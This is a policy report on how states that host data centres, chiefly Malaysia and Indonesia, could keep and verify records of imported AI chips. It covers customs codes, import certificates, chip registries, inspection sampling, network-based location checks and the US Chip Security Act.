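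Countries can add their own digits after the first six in a customs code, so a hosting state doesn't have to wait for an international code. The United States does this regularly, and in July 2026 it gave certified organic vodka its own code, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Export Schedule B Changes Effective July 1, 2026* lists new export codes for hydrogen electrolysers and several chemicals, but none for computers or chips.

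The United States has already written one tariff heading that picks out AI chips by performance. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent duty on some of them, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) tells importers how to declare them. The special heading applies to products in either of two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
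- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, so it falls in the first band. The chips in a GB300 are too fast for either band, so the special heading would not cover them. Other headings exempt chips by use, for example in large American data centres or in research. The special heading would be a bad way to count chips because it exists to collect a duty. But it shows that importers can declare goods by TPP, and a hosting state could write a simpler heading with a minimum TPP and no maximum. Customs would then know which shipments need a list of serial numbers.

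### The Cold War import certificate

Governments once had a routine way to confirm that sensitive goods had arrived. It came from COCOM, a group that restricted strategic exports to certain countries during the Cold War. Singapore has used the same procedure since 1955, according to Singapore Customs' *Import and Export of Goods Covered under Import Certificate and Delivery Verification*. If it applied to a sale of 100 AI servers from an American manufacturer to a data centre company in Singapore, it would work like this:

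1. The data centre company asks Singapore Customs for an import certificate. It promises to import the servers and not to send them elsewhere without permission.
2. The company sends the certificate to the manufacturer, which needs it before it can ship the servers under its US licence.
3. When the servers arrive, Singapore Customs issues a second document, the delivery verification.
4. The company sends this to the manufacturer, which forwards it to BIS.

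BIS asked for delivery verifications only in selected cases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery Verification (DV)*, a rule no longer in force, required the exporter to submit them within 90 days after the last shipment. The description had to match the licence, and the exporter had to tell BIS whether it had shipped all, part or none of the licensed quantity.

The procedure had gaps that a chip record would need to close. A.N. Deringer, a customs broker, notes that officials typically issued the verification from customs records without inspecting the goods, so a false declaration could produce a genuine verification. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, when the United States was the importing country, its customs service would certify only goods that had entered for consumption or gone into a customs warehouse. The importer's duties under the certificate also largely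 ended at delivery. If the data centre company resold the servers a month later, neither document would show it.

In 2015 BIS stopped requiring both documents for its licences. BIS had given its reasons in *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014). The import certificate didn't say who would use the goods or for what, and a delivery verification gave less assurance than a visit. Many other countries didn't ask their exporters for a certificate, which put American companies at a disadvantage. The paperwork was also slow, because a signed original had to go from the foreign government to the importer and then to the American exporter, sometimes by post and sometimes with a translation.

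Most commenters supported the change. One objected that, through the certificate, the importing government learned that sensitive goods were on their way and committed to taking responsibility for later exports. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2015) that the certificate only gave notice of a planned import, and that later exports were the exporter's responsibility. BIS was right about the law, but as the commenter's objection suggests, officials in a hosting state now have no reason to know about a shipment before it arrives.

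The criticisms are weaker for AI chips. An electronic certificate wouldn't need to go by post, and it could include serial numbers and the name of the operator. The procedure also still exists. The American instructions for importers were still in the code in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*, and the State Department may still ask for the documents when companies export arms, as FindLaw notes. Singapore Customs offers certificates even for goods that aren't on Singapore's control list, so if the United States asked for delivery verifications for AI servers, Singapore could probably provide them without changing the list.

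### Hong Kong's import licences

Two years after dropping the import certificate, BIS introduced a similar requirement for one trading hub, Hong Kong. Unusually, Hong Kong requires licences to import strategic goods as well as to export them. From 19 April 2017, BIS's *Support Document Requirements With Respect to Hong Kong* (2017) required exporters of many types of controlled goods to get a copy of the buyer's Hong Kong import licence before shipping. Companies re-exporting such goods from Hong Kong needed a Hong Kong export licence. In both cases, BIS also accepted a written statement from the Hong Kong government that no licence was needed.

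The law firm Akin Gump described this as using American law to make traders obey Hong Kong law. If a buyer hadn't obtained the import licence, the American seller couldn't legally ship. Export Law Blog said the rule made little sense, since BIS had already reviewed the sale and didn't ask to see the Hong Kong papers with the application. This criticism is only partly fair, because the rule gave Hong Kong's officials a chance to examine each buyer and created a second set of documents that investigators could compare with the first.

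The requirement was a weak record of arrivals, though, because an import licence shows only that the goods were allowed in. The exporter also kept the papers and showed them to US officials only on request.

The requirement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Hong Kong import and export licenses* in July 2026. Copying it for Malaysia would achieve little at present, because Malaysia doesn't license imports of AI chips. Its government would only have to publish a statement saying so, which every exporter could use. Malaysia would need to introduce an import licence or a registration step before the requirement could achieve more.

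Malaysia already does something similar for AI chips leaving the country. To get a permit, a company must show the re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification, according to Baker McKenzie. Malaysian officials can therefore link a departure to an American licence. But Baker McKenzie adds that the duty to notify applies only if the trader knows or has reason to suspect a connection with weapons of mass destruction. A company sending servers to an ordinary cloud business in China could argue that it has nothing to report. For a chip record, the duty should apply to every departure.

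### Proposals for chip registries

Researchers have proposed registers of AI chips since at least 2023, when Fist and Grunewald suggested one to support export controls. Owners would have to report possessing, transferring or decommissioning chips, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Some early proposals covered only the United States. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* examined a possible US requirement to register high-end chips and report transfers, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked BIS for a register of large groups of advanced chips in the country.

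Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements on AI. Seven included a register of chip locations, but only two included measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Leaving out such measures is a serious omission if smugglers are moving tens of thousands of chips a year, since none of those chips would be in the register.

The proposals differ over who should report and to whom:

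- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the United States and its allies run the register. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a state-of-the-art chip, from factory to destruction.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have an international body keep a central database of serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers. National customs services would check shipments against it and seize undeclared chips.
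- The draft treaty puts the duty on governments. They would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, whether inside the country or across a border.

All three designs depend on information from early in a chip's life. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that a register is practical because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips as of 2023, and it compares the register to the accounts states keep of nuclear material. A hosting state can't see inside those factories, but it could refuse to release a shipment until the importer submitted the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. The state's record would then start with data from the factory, even without an international register.

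The threshold for reporting matters as much as who has to report. A rule that covered only large groups of chips would spare universities and small companies a lot of work, but smugglers could avoid it by splitting their purchases. If owners with fewer than 100 chips didn't have to report, 74 shell companies could hold the roughly 7,300 chips in the latest Singapore charges without reporting any of them. A better compromise would be to record every import and transfer, however small, and require regular stock reports only from large sites.

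### Cost and trade secrets

Companies are likely to object to the cost. Koopmanschap and Barten left commercial and legal obstacles out of their comparison, so it doesn't help answer that objection, but we can roughly estimate the cost for the country in the example above. If each server held eight chips, the country's 50,000 imported chips would arrive in 6,250 servers. At $50,000 each, the chips would be worth $2.5 billion. If registering each server took $100 of staff time, the total would be $625,000, or 0.025 percent of the chips' value. The government would also have to pay for a database and the people to run it.

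Delay would probably be a bigger problem for operators than paperwork. A data centre can't wait 14 days to send back every faulty board, as it would have to if the draft treaty's notice period applied to repairs. Operators could report repairs afterwards, and give advance notice only when chips were about to change hands or leave the country.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. A full record would show how much computing power each company had, how fast it was growing and where its servers were. Competitors and thieves would like to know this. The old American procedure dealt with a small version of this problem. An importer that didn't want its foreign supplier to learn a customer's name could give the delivery papers to BIS alone. BIS would then issue a notice that confirmed the goods had arrived but didn't name the customer.

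A Malaysian ministry could do the same for a server manufacturer by confirming that 400 servers had reached a registered site without saying whose site it was. But the manufacturer may need the customer's name to notice a lie. An anonymous confirmation of delivery wouldn't have exposed the false end users alleged in the Singapore case.

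## How could outsiders check that the record is true?

A ministry that keeps a chip record mostly writes down what companies tell it. Prosecutors allege that the Singapore defendants lied to Dell and Super Micro about who would use the servers. If they did, they would probably have told a ministry the same thing, and its record would have been false even though it looked in order.

Officials, as well as companies, could make the record false. A customs officer on an ordinary salary could take a bribe to leave a $400,000 server off the list. The government may also prefer not to investigate closely. About half of Malaysia's data centre capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market, and if a ministry announced that 600 chips were missing, it would give Washington a reason to impose the import restrictions it threatened in November 2026. Since a hosting state can lose money by reporting honestly,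 outsiders have good reason to check its figures. They can compare the record with data from other sources, visit the data centres, or use signals from the chips.

### Comparing the record with other data

Companies that export from the United States file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings, but the government doesn't publish them. The paper looks at checks that could start within about a year. One is to trace a random sample of chips through purchase orders, air waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse logs to see whether they reached the buyer named on the licence.

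Outsiders could do something similar for a whole country. Suppose the hosting state recorded 50,000 chips arriving last year, as in the earlier example, but the sellers' records show that they shipped 53,000 there. The missing 3,000 could have an innocent explanation or a guilty one:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Innocent: the chips left in December and arrived in January | Their serial numbers appear in January's arrivals |
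| Innocent: sellers counted replacement parts, which the host recorded as repairs | For each new serial number, the manufacturer received an old part back |
| Innocent: the seller billed a local company but delivered to another country | The air waybill names the other country, and the recipient there has the chips |
| Innocent: the seller and the ministry define an AI chip differently | The missing chips all belong to a few models |
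| Guilty: the importer declared AI servers as ordinary computers | The carrier delivered the servers, but the customs declaration describes something else |
| Guilty: an official left them out | The importer declared them correctly, but the record has no entry |
| Guilty: smugglers diverted them on the way | The trail ends at a freight company or in another hub, and the named buyer never received them |

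Outsiders would rely mainly on the serial numbers to check the record. With only the two totals, a ministry could attribute the whole gap to repairs, and nobody could prove otherwise. That claim would be suspicious, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a country with 64,000 chips would need fewer than 300 replacements a year. The ministry would have to explain why its chips failed ten times as often.

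With serial numbers, officials might find that 2,100 of the 3,000 chips arrived in January, 300 were replacements and 400 went to Thailand. That would leave 200 to investigate, and officials would know who ordered each one.

The sellers' data have gaps too. Manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan, and those shipped directly to Malaysia don't appear in US export filings. The US rule of November 2026 should help because it also covers re-exports to Malaysia, and sellers must report even the exempt sales to American-owned companies, as Morrison Foerster explain. BIS should therefore receive a licence application or a report for each of these sales, at least from sellers who obey the law.

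Chips get harder to follow after a resale. Nvidia sells some directly, but many buyers go through server makers, a few large distributors and many more small resellers. The manufacturer generally isn't liable for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips, so it has limited reason to find out. Avellar and Grunewald expect that document checks will mainly confirm that American companies aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate the checks' effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents.

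Two records can also agree because both repeat the same lie, as when a buyer gives the same false end user to the manufacturer and the ministry. A warehouse's intake log is better evidence than a second form from the buyer, since the warehouse staff may not know what the buyer claimed.

Neighbours' customs data are most useful for finding departures that the host missed. If Hong Kong recorded a sudden increase in servers from Malaysia while Malaysia's record showed no chips leaving for Hong Kong, the mismatch would be worth investigating. Chupilkin and colleagues used a similar comparison to find European goods that never reached Kyrgyzstan. But tariff codes are broad, so a few hundred smuggled servers could easily go unnoticed among legitimate shipments.

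### End-use checks

To verify the record, someone eventually has to look at the chips. BIS export control officers at some US embassies and consulates carry out end-use checks, along with agents who travel from the United States. Some of these checks happen before a sale, to find out whether the buyer is a real business.

The officers need the host government to permit the visit and the company to let them in. A company that refuses may end up on the Unverified List and find it harder to buy American goods. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not to a shell company that has already sent its servers to China.

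BIS can't make many visits. GAO's figures for 2008 to 2010 work out at about 270 checks a year in 13 transshipment countries, for all dual-use goods combined. In the mid-2020s BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad and completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year worldwide. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects once a year would use about a tenth of those checks.

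The administration has asked for much more money for BIS, which had $191 million in fiscal 2024. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* asked for $303 million, including $106 million for 226 new enforcement positions. These were supposed to more than double the number of export control officers abroad and add agents at home, where each agent was already handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave BIS short of resources, and Congress doesn't have to grant the request.

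More visits won't help if inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set up non-working replicas before an inspection, in place of servers they had already shipped. They put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Counting the servers and reading the stickers would not have exposed the replicas.

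Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who shows inspectors around, checking stickers for tampering, and testing whether the equipment works. Cryptographic attestation is a stronger but slower check. Modern AI chips each contain a unique secret key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to produce a reply, and the computer checks the reply against the manufacturer's data. Neither a plastic replica nor a cheaper chip with a copied sticker can produce the correct reply.

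Inspectors also need to know what they should find. BIS's files show how many chips companies have shipped to a customer over time, not how many the customer has now. BIS requires certain pre-approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but its general recordkeeping rules don't require such logs. A chip record would therefore make end-use checks more useful, and the checks would make the record more credible. Without a record, inspectors can still catch crude fraud, such as when a company has bought 20,000 chips but its only building has room for 2,000.

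### How many chips should inspectors check?

Inspectors can't test all 64,000 chips in the example country, but they don't have to. Suppose 1,200 of the chips on the record are missing. If inspectors choose chips at random from the whole list, their chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

chance = 1 − (1 − missing chips ÷ listed chips)^(number of checks)

With 159 checks, this gives 1 − (1 − 1,200 ÷ 64,000)^159, or about 95 percent. The formula ignores that inspectors won't pick the same chip twice, but this makes almost no difference with a sample this small.

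The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing, so a country with ten times as many chips and the same share missing would also need 159. Small losses are much harder to find. If only 120 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 1,600 checks for the same 95 percent chance. Even if 159 checks find nothing missing, quite a lot of smuggling could still have occurred, since 1,200 chips at $50,000 each are worth $60 million.

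The calculation also requires inspectors to draw their sample from the whole country, which is awkward if the chips are at 40 sites. A random sample of 159 chips would usually include some from 39 or all 40 sites. A team with a limited travel budget might instead visit 10 sites and check the chips there. If all 1,200 missing chips are recorded at one site that is actually empty, the team has only a 25 percent chance of visiting it.

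| Plan | Chance if the 1,200 are spread evenly over all sites | Chance if they are all missing from one site |
|---|---|---|
| Check 159 chips from the whole national list | 95% | 95% |
| Check 159 chips at 10 random sites | About 95% | 25% |
| Check every chip at 10 random sites | 100% | 25% |

If all the missing chips came from one of the 40 sites, inspectors who visited 10 sites would have a 25 percent chance of finding the loss, even if they tested all of the roughly 16,000 chips there. They would have to visit 38 sites to raise that chance to 95 percent. Smugglers who knew that inspectors were sampling sites rather than individual chips would therefore have reason to take chips from one site instead of many.

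Inspectors can improve their odds of catching a false record by choosing some sites that look suspicious. The 1,200 chips and their servers would use more than a megawatt when running, so an empty site should have an unusually low electricity bill. The team also has to arrive with little warning, or the operator could borrow servers from another site. If one company owns several sites, inspectors may need to visit them on the same day.

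Auditors could also check more sites without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera and which server to open. Since software can now fake live video, the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as asking someone to hold up a code. A video walkthrough costs less than a visit but is easier to fake.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. A chip's owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. They argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, but that depends on how many chips are sampled. At the 0.45 percent replacement rate, 64,000 chips would need about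 290 swaps a year, so 159 requests would increase the total by more than half. That still seems manageable, although embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Inspectors would not find a chip that was never on the list through any of these samples. The IAEA faced this completeness problem in Iraq, and later began considering a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities when deciding what to inspect. For chips, this could include electricity connections, satellite images, purchases of cooling equipment and the sellers' records described above.

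### Location checks built into chips

In principle, a chip could help verify its own location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, found that the most promising approach was to measure how long the chip takes to respond to a signal.

The signal, or ping, comes from a landmark server at a known location. The chip uses its secret key to prove its identity and sends a reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so:

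maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and about 17 even by a radio link at the speed of light.

A long delay proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be slow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald therefore describes the method as a way to rule out that a chip is further away than it should be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that software estimates where the chip is by combining the delays from several landmark servers, and describes network-based methods as useful supporting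 evidence but not sufficient on their own.

Estimates vary on how precisely location checks can place a chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres), and the CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Both organisations support a US bill that could require such checks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

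A location check with an error of 50 miles couldn't reliably show whether a chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The Malaysian state of Johor, where many data centres are, is separated from Singapore by a narrow strait, and the Indonesian island of Batam is about 20 kilometres from Singapore on the other side. Nor could the check confirm the building or rack in a chip record. The Foundation for American Innovation says this accuracy is enough to identify the country almost every time. That may be true for telling Malaysia from China, which is what American officials care about most.

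The system wouldn't cost much. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Researchers disagree about how soon the system could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald say it could start within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that it would take two to four years.

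Smugglers could cheat by adding delays, which make a chip's location less certain, or by using unusually fast private cables, which make it seem closer to a landmark than it is. Such cables can't carry signals faster than light, but they can mislead software that estimates distance from the delays on ordinary networks. Smugglers could also take over a landmark server. The most worrying possibility is that someone with physical access to a chip extracts its secret key. A computer in Johor could then send the replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. To prevent this, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead of by keys. The method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

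The method also doesn't work while chips are switched off, so it can't track them through a port or a warehouse. A chip that stops responding might be broken, in storage or on its way to China. Officials would need a rule for these cases, such as requiring owners to account for any chip that hasn't responded for two weeks.

### Nvidia's tool and the US bill

Nvidia already offers a version of this technology, called Fleet Intelligence, which can verify chips' identity and location. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the software. It is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. An American server company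 with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped get its sales approved.

Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's attestation feature works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so older chips such as the H100 would need another kind of check. Nvidia says the data can support BIS audits. A hosting state that wants to compare the data with its own record would have to negotiate access.

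The Chip Security Act could make some form of checking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

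On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Chip Security Act and other chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. It had not yet done so on 4 December.

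The act might not lead to location checks, because the March version allowed "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option for the "chip security mechanism" it told the Commerce Department to require. Commerce had up to a year to impose that requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that operators could prepare for periodic visits by moving the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this practical objection is sound, and the alleged Super Micro replicas illustrate it. Commerce could fix this by making the visits random.

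Hosting states may also worry that the United States could use the same software to switch off their data centres. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them.

### Who is using the chips?

The chip record could pass every test and be accurate without showing who uses the chips. Even if all 64,000 chips are at the right sites, have matching serial numbers and respond to pings from nearby, an AI company in Shenzhen could be renting 2,000 of them over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary in Singapore.

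The US rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of use by requiring a licence for AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster, these are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in places under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. Whether a chip in Malaysia complies with US law can therefore depend on who owns the customer, which can change while the chip stays in place.

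To find out who is using the chips, outsiders would need the cloud company's contracts, payment records and logs of how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, which would raise questions about, for example, a small logistics firm that rented 2,000 chips, but they rate this check's effectiveness as low. They think auditing how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer would work better, but nobody currently does this to verify compliance with export controls.

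Even these audits could miss a company that rented 200 chips from each of ten providers, using a different subsidiary each time. Each provider might honestly conclude that 200 chips was too few to be "significant". To catch this, someone would have to combine the customer data from all ten, and cloud companies have good reasons not to share it with their competitors or a foreign government.

Investigators could at least use the chip record to find out which company operates each server, so they would know whose customer list to request. But the record wouldn't show whether a customer was training an AI model for the Chinese military or predicting the weather.

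### Can the funder also be the checker?

The United States is the obvious candidate to check the record. It has the exporters' filings, it can make licences conditional on access to data centres, and it has a strong interest in finding smuggled chips. It might also be paying for the record through EXBS.

If American officials have spent several years and a few million dollars helping a ministry build a database, they have a conflict of interest in checking it, because they won't be eager to report that it is full of false entries. The State Department could leave the checking to BIS, but both answer to the same president. He may want to reward a military partner or punish a government in a trade dispute, and either motive could affect how officials treat an ambiguous gap of 200 chips.

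Manufacturers also have a conflict of interest. Nvidia visits customers after delivery to check whether its products are still there, and it knows its chips better than any government inspector, but it makes money from those customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors, which would also spare its small staff a lot of travel. No such system exists yet. If the data centres chose and paid the auditors, strict ones might soon lose their clients, so it would be safer for someone else to assign them.

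How impartial a record must be depends on who has to believe it. When BIS decides whether to license a sale to Malaysia, it mainly has to trust its own inspectors. Investors, other supplier countries and the Malaysian public have less reason to accept an American verdict, especially if the evidence is secret. Adding a second government or an outside auditor to the inspection team would help them trust the result, as would publishing the sampling method before drawing the sample.

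The hosting state also needs a way to challenge a finding. If American inspectors report 200 missing chips, the ministry should get the serial numbers and a chance to look for the chips before Washington decides on a penalty. Singapore has complained that it got limited American help with Super Micro, which suggests that hosting states can't count on this kind of cooperation.

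## What assistance would hosting states need, and would they accept it?

Singapore asked for Super Micro's records only after the servers had gone. A hosting state that agrees to start a chip record could ask for such information in advance, as a condition of accepting assistance. EXBS and EU P2P could soon supply some of the other help it would need, because they already help draft rules and train customs officers. But they have little experience counting goods that are already inside a country, and EXBS can't by itself promise American data or easier access to chips.

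### Five kinds of help

| Part of the package | What existing programs could supply | What would be new to them |
|---|---|---|
| Import notice rule | Legal drafting, with the Philippine rules on imports as a model | Duties to report installation and in-country transfers |
| Shared database for customs and the licensing office | Licensing software and training | Serial numbers and a running balance for each operator |
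| Training to recognise AI servers | Courses, online modules and local trainers | Up-to-date pictures and labels from server makers |
| Count of existing stock | Very little | A counting method, and inspectors who know data centres |
| Data exchange with exporting states | Contacts between licensing offices | A standing agreement to share serial numbers |

Suppose a data centre company in Johor ords 50 AI servers. Before the servers shipped, an import notice rule would require the company to send the ministry the manufacturer's list of serial numbers, the operator's name and the address of the site. A computer would issue a reference number straight away, and the company would put it on the customs declaration. Customs officers would release the crates if the number was valid and the labels matched the list. The company would then have 30 days to confirm that it had installed the servers,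 and an official would call if it didn't.

Unlike an import licence, a notice doesn't require anyone's permission. Officials lose the chance to refuse a suspicious buyer, but they don't need reviewers or an appeals process, and honest companies don't wait weeks for their servers. A notice is probably the better choice for a government that mainly wants to know which chips are in its country. The government can introduce licences later if it needs to refuse some buyers. Smugglers won't file notices, so customs officers also need the power to hold AI servers that arrive without one.

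The shared database would let officials compare the documents. If a notice lists 400 chips but the customs declaration covers only 392, the database could flag the difference the same day, whereas two offices with separate systems might not notice it until the annual count. Tracker, the US-funded licensing database, could be a starting point, though programmers would probably have to extend it. They should also limit what each user can see. A customs officer needs the serial numbers for one shipment but doesn't need the address of every data centre in the country, and thieves might pay for those addresses.

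Training is the easiest assistance for donors to provide. An officer who has learned to spot centrifuge parts can learn what an eight-chip server looks like, weighs and costs. Manufacturers release new models so often that the material would quickly go out of date. Donors would therefore do better to train local instructors and send them new pictures each year than to give one long course.

Counting the existing stock is the least familiar part. In the earlier example, a country had 64,000 chips in about 8,000 eight-chip servers at 40 sites. Inspectors wouldn't have to open every server, because data centre software can usually list the serial numbers of the chips it manages. Each operator could send in a list, and inspectors could check a random sample. If a team of four inspectors spent two days at each site, the visits would take 80 working days, or about four months. The United States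 has some experience of counting existing stock, though not through EXBS. From the 1990s, its Energy Department helped Russia and other former Soviet states account for the nuclear material they already had.

Data exchange is mainly a political problem. US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing them is in the national interest, so a State Department trainer can't offer them to a ministry. A limited exchange might be easier to agree on. For example, the exporting state could send the serial numbers of 400 servers, and the hosting state could reply that 392 had arrived. Neither government would have to name the customer unless the other eight stayed missing. This exchange would reveal missing servers, but it wouldn't show whether the declared end user was the real one.

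The import notice should come first, because every month without it adds chips that officials will have to trace later. The count should follow soon after and refer to a fixed date, such as 31 March, so that officials can add later arrivals to it. The database could begin as a well-protected spreadsheet. Negotiations over data exchange should start at the same time as the notice, because they may take longest. The Philippines followed roughly the reverse order, introducing controls on imports last.

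### Malaysia would start by counting

Malaysia has an export control law and requires a permit for AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but it doesn't know how many are already there. Companies have been importing chips for years, so an import notice alone would miss most of them. Malaysia should therefore count the chips at its working data centres while its lawyers draft the notice.

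This may be a good time to count the chips in Malaysia. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to the country in late November 2026, so few new chips should arrive while the halt lasts. Operators could still move chips between sites during the count.

A count would also help the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani. In November he said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and that it would need the shipping manifests before it could act, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He is right that a government shouldn't punish a company on a rumour, but if it waits for others to supply the documents, it will learn about missing chips only after somebody else has found them. With a count, his officials could compare what a tenant imported with what it still has, and ask the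 tenant to explain any difference.

On 19 November, Malaysia announced a review of chip shipments. Customs and enforcement agencies are to help with it, Alhadjri and Zain reported. If the reviewers write down serial numbers and sites, as well as deciding whether each company broke the law, the review could provide an initial, partial record of the chips and where they are.

Malaysia's strategic trade law is a poor basis for the import notice because it covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, but not imports. The country's customs law may be more useful, since it lets the finance minister put conditions on imports by order. If government lawyers agree that this power is broad enough, the notice wouldn't need a new act of parliament. Transfers within the country don't pass through customs, so the duty to report them would fit better in the data centre law that Malaysia is considering,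 as would the inspectors' right to enter data centres.

Malaysia needs less help with basic export control law than many EXBS partners do. It would benefit more from funding for staff who can inspect data centres than from further seminars on licensing.

### Indonesia would start with the law

Indonesia has no known general law on dual-use exports, but its customs law and a 2014 trade law allow it to restrict some imports and exports. Before a donor pays for software, Indonesian lawyers should find out whether either law lets officials require serial numbers, make operators report transfers and penalise those who don't. Without such powers, officials would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, which companies with something to hide would be the least likely to offer.

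If the existing laws are broad enough, Indonesia could issue a narrow regulation on reporting AI chips and leave a full export control law for later. Waiting for the full law would be risky, because the Philippines took ten years to pass one. The regulation should cover chips leaving the country as well as chips arriving. Indonesian officials still couldn't refuse an export merely because it broke American law, but they would know that the chips had left.

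Indonesia's government would also have to decide who keeps the record. Its communications and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures in response to the US controls, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). But the customs service belongs to the finance ministry, and the trade ministry would normally handle export licences. If nobody settles this early, a data centre might have to send the same list to all three ministries, and their totals could differ.

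Much of Indonesia's data centre capacity is still unbuilt, but the first count of chips already in the country may be difficult. If most of Megaspeed's hardware went there, as the anonymous official alleged, inspectors would have to look for chips outside the sites that companies declare.

The State Department's 2026 grant for legal support includes Malaysia but not Indonesia. EU P2P works with Indonesia and could help with the regulation. On 1 December, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States was ready to set up secure export cooperation on AI with Indonesia. If talks follow, Indonesia could offer to report chip arrivals in return for easier access. It would be better placed to make that offer if its lawyers had already confirmed that it could keep the promise.

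### The US rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, a Malaysian company could usually buy AI chips from the United States without a licence and rent them to customers in China. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November restricts both the sale and the rental.

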